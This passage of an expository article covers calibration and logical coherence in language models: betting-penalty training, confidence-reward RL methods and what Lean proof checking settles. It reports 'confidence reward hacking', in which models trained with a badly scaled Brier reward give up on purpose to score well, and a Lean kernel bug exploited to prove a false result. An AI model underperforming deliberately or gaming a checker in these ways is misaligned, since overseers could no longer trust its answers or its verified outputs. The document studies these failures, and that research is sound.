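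More text or a larger network would not help, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the true frequencies in the text and the training penalty is calculated separately for each context. The predictor also learns only how often people assert the statement, so it makes no difference that the statement is a theorem.

Dragonevskiy accepts that style in the training text is real evidence about who is writing, and that a predictor can rationally use it. But he argues that a user chooses the style or language of a question freely, so this choice is not evidence about whether the statement is true. A model trained only to predict text has no way to learn this. He therefore describes the problem as a mismatch between simulating authors and assisting users, not as an error in Bayesian reasoning.

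The reply is convincing for arithmetic, where a question means the same thing in both styles, but weaker when style changes the meaning. A botanist and a cook can give different answers about whether a tomato is a fruit and both be right, so someone has to decide which rewordings should leave a credence unchanged.

### Training a model against a bookmaker

Dragonevskiy first measured the exploitability of four small chat models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if every model's median exploitability was below 0.05. The highest median was 0.024, so by that rule the models were already coherent enough.

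He continued the experiments because there were large violations that the medians didn't show. When he asked the 7B model the same questions in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format, a trader could make a guaranteed average profit of 0.064. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median exploitability was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths.

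The medians were also low partly because many credences were saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy used entropy to give each credence a confidence score, from 0 for a credence of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. The 7B model scored close to 1 on most items. Even its 10th percentile was at least 0.70 for every type of question, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05. Some questions were about invented people and objects, for which the credence should have been 0.5. The 7B model was therefore almost perfectly coherent but also almost certain, even when it had no basis for certainty. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much less confident about invented things than about real ones.

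In the first training experiment, a program calculated the most profitable bets against the 1.5B model, either on a statement and its negation or on one statement in two formats. Training penalized the model for the profit from these bets while also teaching it facts. Control copies learned the same facts without the penalty. On new statements, the median exploitability for negation was 0.331 for the controls and 0.003 for the penalized copies.

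However, two of the four penalized runs had collapsed, with accuracy falling to chance on questions such as "A is taller than B and B is taller than C; is A taller than C?" Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, neither of which a bookmaker could exploit. In one, the model gave everything a credence of 0.5. In the other, its credences were extreme and mutually consistent but had little to do with the truth.

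He then added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, and ran ten copies.

| Measure on new statements | Untrained | Facts only | Facts, betting penalty and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median exploitability | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, average guaranteed profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Correct answers about facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten runs passed his test for stability. The combination also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. At 7 billion parameters, the combination eliminated the measured negation violations, but accuracy on facts fell to 51.3% in one run in four. This did not happen in four further runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger Brier penalty.

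Copies trained with the Brier penalty but no bookmaker help separate the effects of the two penalties. Their negation exploitability was 0.118, less than half that of the controls, because the Brier penalty taught them the right answer for both a statement and its negation. Only the betting penalty made answers agree across formats. Without it, the average profit from betting against the copies across formats was 0.137, no better than for the controls.

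An alternative to training is to move a model's conflicting credences to the nearest coherent values. On 412 statements, this raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of formats. The drop is consistent with Joyce's result that coherent credences can be closer to the truth whatever the truth is, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a credence falls. For example, if a model gives a true statement 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in the other, moving both to 0.4 lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.80 to 0.72 but makes the one right answer wrong.

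### An earlier experiment with invented authors

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained 60 small networks from scratch on an artificial language that could only express how 200 objects ranked. For each network, 15 simulated authors, whose rankings were internally consistent but differed from one another, wrote 100,000 texts. To measure a network's credence that one object ranked below another, the researchers masked the symbol for that relation and recorded the probability the network gave it.

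A ranking language is a hard case because majority opinions can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three authors rank objects as A < B < C, B < C < A and C < A < B. Two of the three accept A < B, two accept B < C, and two accept C < A, so the majority opinions form a loop. Credences of 2/3 in each claim are still coherent, since they are averages of consistent opinions. But a network that asserted every claim with a credence above 1/2 would contradict itself.

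After this first stage, the networks were inconsistent, although every author had been consistent. Betz and Richardson then trained each network for 300 steps on texts it wrote starting from its strongest beliefs. The networks' credences gradually became more coherent and better aligned with rules such as transitivity, without a bookmaker or any truth labels. The rankings were random, so the networks had no truth to learn. The experiment shows that a network can become more coherent by working out the consequences of what it already believes, but the same process could entrench a mistake.

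### Why rewarding correct answers encourages overconfidence

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common method, samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 even if the model states it as certain. Declining to answer gets a reward of 0. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although the trained model solved only about 40% of the problems.

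Ma and colleagues attribute this to a theorem that the best policy must put all its probability on a single correct response. The theorem is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. Still, the reward does not encourage a model to keep its probabilities spread out, and a model whose probabilities are concentrated on questions it has mastered may also keep them concentrated on questions it has not.

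Training of this kind can also damage the ranking of answers by confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO in effect widens the total gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses. This doesn't guarantee a better AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right responses above wrong ones. Suppose the right response leads by 1 in one pair and trails by 1 in another. Changing these gaps from +1 and −1 to +4 and −2 raises the total from 0 to 2 but leaves the second pair in the wrong order. The paper's alternative method gives more weight to pairs that are close or in the wrong order. On the 2025 AIME, it gave a 7B model an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for GRPO, at similar accuracy.

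### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a direct remedy called RLCR. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

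The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² is larger for likelier answers, the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be correct. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40. Switching to an answer with a 20% chance of being correct, and stating 0.2, would earn only 0.04.

Over many questions, the probability p is in effect the share of answers that are right, among answers the model can't tell apart. It isn't an objective chance, because an answer to a sum is already right or wrong.

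Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Maths: correct | Maths: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

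The correctness reward reduced calibration error on the subject used for training, mainly because accuracy caught up with already high confidence. But on other subjects, the HotpotQA model's error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is much better but still large.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence number, but the analysis was not the main cause of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

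### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident and that its more confident responses are more often correct. Under these assumptions, a training step that makes correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, but improving calibration requires lowering it.

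This is consistent with the calculation for RLCR, which concerns the best final behaviour rather than the path to it. The proof also treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target when it calculates how to improve calibration, although accuracy changes too. It therefore doesn't show that accuracy and calibration must conflict, although they can. For example, if a step raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 and confidence from 0.90 to 0.92, accuracy improves and the gap between the two shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32.

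The method, DCPO, rewards the words of the solution for correctness and the words of the confidence statement for calibration, so that neither reward directly affects the other part. The target for the stated confidence combines the correctness of the response with the share of correct responses in its group. Qwen3-8B gave these results across five sets of competition mathematics problems when it stated its confidence.

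| Training | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was more accurate than RLCR and about equally well calibrated. RLCR was only 0.9 percentage points less accurate than GRPO when the GRPO model also had to state a confidence, but 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO without that requirement, which reached 60.4%. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and doubled its calibration error, which is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

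DCPO's reward does not guarantee calibration, because it penalizes the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose 70% of the responses in a group are right, the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, and the target is the average of the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's share of right responses. The target is then 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model minimizes its average penalty by stating a confidence of 0.85, although the calibrated value is 0.70. DCPO may still work well in practice.

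### When it pays to be wrong

A badly designed confidence reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR is enough to create the incentive. An honest model then expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

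which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With a 30% chance of being right, trying earns −0.12 on average. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so giving up pays better.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this. Besides making honest confidence optimal, the reward must never be lower for a right answer than for a wrong one with the same stated confidence. With a Brier penalty multiplied by k, a right answer stated with zero confidence gets a reward of 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so k can't exceed 1, the value RLCR uses.

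Qwen2.5-3B was trained with several rewards. One of them, Log-1, adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, where q is the model's confidence that its answer is right. The HotpotQA questions in this table come from a version of the dataset with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Being wrong pays when p is below | DeepMath, easy: correct | HotpotQA, easy: correct | HotpotQA, hard: correct |
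|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty (RLCR) | Never | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 0.50 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 0.65 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionately more on hard questions, as we would expect if the model gave up where its chances were poor. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy even on hard questions, so a model doesn't always learn to give up in this way.

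A model that always answers "Unknown" with zero confidence has a calibration error of 0. Like the collapsed copies of Qwen, it is useless even though it has the property that training rewarded.

### Whether better calibration brings coherence

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that calibration on each question guarantees coherence only on average. Suppose a model gives A a credence of 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, but always gives not-A a credence of 0.5. If A is true half the time, both sets of credences are perfectly calibrated. But the two credences add up to 1.5 when A is true and 0.5 when it is false, so their sum equals 1, as coherence requires, only on average.

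A stronger kind of calibration guarantees coherence. It requires a model's credences to match the frequencies for every combination of answers the model gives to related questions. If a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.6 to not-A, it can't meet this standard, because A would have to be true in 70% of such cases and false in 60%. Ordinary calibration tests don't check combinations of answers, because they score each question separately.

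Researchers can still use the average link between coherence and calibration to detect miscalibration without knowing any answers. Jev's developer trained it for calibrated decisions, but it assigned an average probability of 0.380 to the labels in Li and colleagues' questions, when exactly one in three was right. Its average calibration error on these questions must therefore be at least 0.047. Kato applied a more general version of this reasoning to four systems, including Jev, and established lower bounds on calibration error between 0.029 and 0.194 in all seven confirmatory tests.

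Training results also suggest a partial link between calibration and coherence. RLCR scores confidence in one answer at a time, without comparing rival answers. Yet when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same HotpotQA question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the totals clustered around 1. On other subjects the totals exceeded 1, but by less than after training for correctness alone. Dragonevskiy's copies trained with only a Brier penalty improved on negation but not across formats.

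### Transfer to untrained logical forms

A model might learn to handle negation consistently only for the wording used in training. To test this, Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5 with the Russian for "it is not the case that" and tested it with the Russian for "it is false that". The model's median exploitability on the new wording was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control, so most of the improvement carried over. Its median exploitability was below 0.00001 on the trained wording, so some of the effect was specific to that phrase.

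Transfer to other logical forms was less clear. Dragonevskiy predicted from the ladder theorem that training on pairs of statements would not improve coherence on triples. For conjunction, the 1.5B model's average exploitability was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after the first experiment, as he predicted. For transitivity, it fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015 in the ten-run experiment, contrary to the prediction, though there was very little incoherence to begin with. Teaching facts alone raised it to 0.020, so the penalties' more important effect may be to prevent ordinary training from making the model less coherent.

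Other methods have produced limited transfer. For example, decision diagrams made Llama more consistent on rewritten rules, and negation training carried over to new sets of questions. In July 2026, Matta and colleagues described training directly against conjunction or entailment violations as unexplored. Dragonevskiy used conjunction only as a test.

His bookmaker also never bet on a tautology. Such a bet would be easy to add, and training with it could show whether certainty learned on short tautologies extends to long ones the model has not seen.

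## How doubt accumulates in a proof and what a proof checker settles

A model's credences can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so anyone relying on its reasoning needs to know how much doubt about the steps carries over to the conclusion. Probability theory sets a limit on that doubt, and a proof checker can remove most of it.

### Adding up the doubts

The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false, U(A) = 1 − P(A). In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because that sum counts a case more than once if several premises fail in it. Therefore

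U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + ... + U(premise n).

The philosopher Ernest Adams based a system of probability logic on this result, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing it in 1966.

Suppose a model starts from something certain and reasons through 20 steps, each using one new premise with a credence of 0.99. The uncertainties add up to 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, so the conclusion must have a credence of at least 0.80. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, which raises the minimum to about 0.82.

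| Steps | Minimum credence in the conclusion | Minimum if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

This calculation is useful in arithmetic only if the reasoner treats it as possible that a step is wrong, as Hacking's norm allows. Otherwise every correct step has a probability of 1 and there are no doubts to add.

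A conclusion can remain probable despite many uncertain premises if some of them are redundant. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports. Their uncertainties add up to 10, which is more than 1, so the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. On average 6.29 of them are wrong, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29 / 30, or about 0.21, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.79.

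A second derivation of the same result also adds redundancy, but it may not help. Suppose two derivations each have a 0.20 chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that both derivations contain one is 0.04. If the errors always occur together, it is still 0.20. Adams and Levine treat independence as an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from logic. The assumption is doubtful when the same model produces both derivations, because it could misuse the same definition in both.

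### Why high confidence in a conclusion can be coherent

Dragonevskiy extends Adams's bound to credences that are only approximately coherent. At each step, he lets the credence in the conclusion fall short of Adams's minimum by up to δ. For n steps, each with at most m extra premises of uncertainty at most ε,

U(conclusion) ≤ U(starting statement) + n(mε + δ).

In the 20-step chain, m = 1 and ε = 0.01. If δ = 0.01, the conclusion's uncertainty can reach 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, so its minimum credence drops from 0.80 to 0.60. If δ = 0.04, the minimum is 0. Lapses that look minor when steps are tested one at a time can therefore remove any guarantee about a long argument's conclusion.

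Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in a derived claim gives a bookmaker a guaranteed profit. A penalty for overconfidence would be useful, because a mistaken step in generated text becomes part of the input for the next step, and the model's final confidence may not reflect the error. But the formula sets only a minimum for confidence, so it directly penalizes only underconfidence.

Suppose the model gives the conclusion of the 20-step chain a credence of 0.70. A bookmaker sells the model a ticket on each premise that pays $1 if the premise is true, for $19.80 in total. The bookmaker then buys a similar ticket on the conclusion from the model for $0.70, and has $19.10 left. If the conclusion is true, the bookmaker owes at most $20 and collects $1. If it is false, at least one premise is also false, so the bookmaker owes at most $19. Either way, the bookmaker gains at least 10 cents.

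The same bets would not work against a credence of 0.95. A conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, and there may be other evidence for it. For example, someone who has checked by division that 8,191 is prime should stay confident after reading a dubious proof that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Adams's results give only lower bounds, and that Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson showed how to also calculate upper bounds.

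An upper bound requires a further logical link between the conclusion and the premises. Suppose each premise in the chain has the form "if the previous statement is true, so is the next", and is false only when the previous statement is true and the next is false. The final conclusion then entails the last premise, so by No Drop, credence in the conclusion can't exceed the 0.99 assigned to that premise. Any credence in the conclusion from 0.80 to 0.99 is coherent.

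The encyclopedia also gives an example in which the premises' probabilities determine the conclusion's. The premises are "p or q", with a probability of 6/7, and "if p then q", with a probability of 5/7, and the conclusion is q. The conclusion is true exactly when both premises are. The premises can't both be false, because "p or q" is false only when p is false, which makes "if p then q" true. Their uncertainties of 1/7 and 2/7 therefore add up to 3/7, so q must have a probability of 4/7, and a bookmaker could exploit any higher credence.

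Dragonevskiy's claim about overconfidence holds where constraints like this cap the model's confidence. A user can create such a cap by asking how likely it is that every step of a proof is correct, instead of how likely the theorem is to be true. For the 20-step chain, the answer can't coherently exceed 0.99, and it must be about 0.82 if the model treats the steps as independent.

### When a model accepts a statement and its negation

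Contradictory premises are especially dangerous because in classical logic they entail every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) calls a logic with this property explosive. *Paraconsistent Logics* traces a short argument for this entailment to the twelfth century. Suppose an automated system accepts both "8,191 is prime" and "8,191 is not prime". From the first, it can infer "8,191 is prime or the bridge is safe". Since it also accepts that 8,191 is not prime, it can infer that the bridge is safe. It could prove in the same way that the bridge is not safe.

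The contradiction may be spread over several statements. In an example from *Qiana* (2026), Juliet is dead, Juliet has a pulse, anything with a pulse is alive, and nothing is both alive and dead. In classical logic, these four statements entail that Elvis is alive.

Adams's bound offers no protection if the credences break negation complementarity. If a model gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.9 to its negation, the uncertainties add up to only 0.2. The bound then requires a credence of at least 0.80 both that the bridge in the bridge argument is safe and that it is not. With coherent credences, the two uncertainties add up to 1, so the required minimum is 0.

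A program that acts on every statement whose credence reaches a threshold can go wrong even if it makes no logical inferences. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and a model gives 0.85 to "the payment is authorized" and 0.80 to "the payment is not authorized". The program will pay if it checks the first statement and block the payment if it checks the second. If the model instead rejected both statements, as Qwen3.8-27B often did with negated labels, the program would do neither.

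Coherence prevents this conflict when the threshold is above 0.5, but the accepted statements can still be inconsistent as a group. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a coherent reasoner gives each ticket a 0.999 chance of losing. A system that accepts everything above 0.99 will accept that each ticket loses and also that one of them wins. This is the lottery paradox, and a program that uses classical logic could infer anything from the contradiction. Carrying the uncertainties forward, as Adams's bound does, is safer than treating every accepted statement as certain.

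Another option is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every other statement. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) connects a language model to a reasoning program that uses such a logic. For each basic statement, the program receives one value for whether the model could verify it and another for whether the model could refute it. The logic keeps a contradiction from spreading to unrelated conclusions, but someone still has to find out which answer is right.

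### What a proof checker replaces

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, so the user doesn't need a separate credence for each step. This matters most for long proofs. Someone reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have a credence of 0.9999999 in each line, but the uncertainties would add up to 1.7, and Adams's bound would guarantee nothing. After a successful check, only a few doubts remain, about the checker and the statement.

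A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a theorem can look finished in the editor even when an earlier result it depends on uses "sorry". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to find these gaps by listing every axiom a theorem relies on. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and for these it recommends comparator, a tool that checks that the theorem matches a trusted statement and can run several independently written kernels on the proof. This still assumes, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound, that no bugs affect all the kernels at once, and that the trusted statement is correct.

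Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", but it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to prove "False", and therefore any theorem, even when the user ran comparator. The independent kernel nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda.

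Lean's developers pushed a fix for a soundness bug in its kernel an hour after receiving the report, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, mentions such bugs but still considers a formalized proof much more likely to be correct than a long and novel informal one. That is a good reason to give a formalized proof a credence very close to 1, but a credence of exactly 1 could not have been lowered after news of the bug.

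### Whether Lean has checked the intended statement

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between the statement encoded in Lean, the theorem in the published paper, and the achievement advertised in the announcement. Lean checks only the first. They examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. One apparent error came from the review process, when software extracting text from a PDF dropped a bar from a formula and turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

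Khaitan and colleagues, who compared a model's forecasts with its success on open conjectures, also describe what their Lean proofs do not settle. Two of the model's answers worked only because the written problem left out conditions. One problem was whether every function satisfying a certain equation and some other conditions had to be quadratic. The equation contained derivatives of a positive quantity raised to the power a, and the written problem allowed a = 0. When a = 0, the power equals 1 and its derivatives are 0, so every function the problem allowed satisfied the equation. The model gave ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, which is not quadratic.

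The other problem concerned generalized surfaces that have a weight at each point. The mathematicians meant the weights to be whole numbers, but the written version omitted this, and the model built a counterexample from parallel planes with fractional weights. Lean correctly verified both answers to the problems as written, but neither answer settled the conjecture the mathematicians intended.

Other proofs depended on geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, doesn't yet include. Khaitan and colleagues added these facts to the theorems as hypotheses, so Lean verified only that the results follow from them. A list of the axioms a proof uses doesn't show these hypotheses, because they are part of the theorem's statement. If the hypotheses contradicted one another, the theorem would be provable whatever its conclusion, so a reader has to examine them too.

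To look for mismatches, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English without repairing mistakes, and a second model compare the translation with the original problem. In earlier drafts, this audit caught a missing change of scale, which would have made one condition meaningless, and a missing requirement that the surface have fractional weights. The second model judged all 13 final statements faithful, including the two that exploited missing conditions, because comparing a statement with the original problem can't reveal conditions that the problem itself left out.

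Models also make mistakes in these comparisons. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, tested two models on 98 definitions and results from three papers. In one mismatch, the paper required a single constant that worked in every case, but the Lean statement allowed a different constant for each case, which is a much weaker claim. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no single number is larger than all of them.

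| Model | Fully formalized results that it recognized | Reports of full formalization that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.4% | 0% |

Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so these percentages are based on few cases. Each model classified at least 96 of the items the same way in all three runs, so asking the same model again would catch few of its mistakes.

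*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that uses different models. It removes comments that could bias the comparison, then compares statements both directly and by translating them back. *M2F* (2026) relies on a human expert for the final check, because models that review one another's work can share the same weaknesses.

Adams's bound can be used to combine the doubts that remain after a proof checker accepts a proof. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.99 in each of three assumed geometric facts, 0.999 in the checker's verdict, and 0.95 that the Lean statement matches the intended conjecture. The uncertainties add up to 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.081, so the reader's credence in the conjecture should be at least 0.919. The reader could reduce this total most by studying the Lean statement and its definitions rather than rereading the proof.
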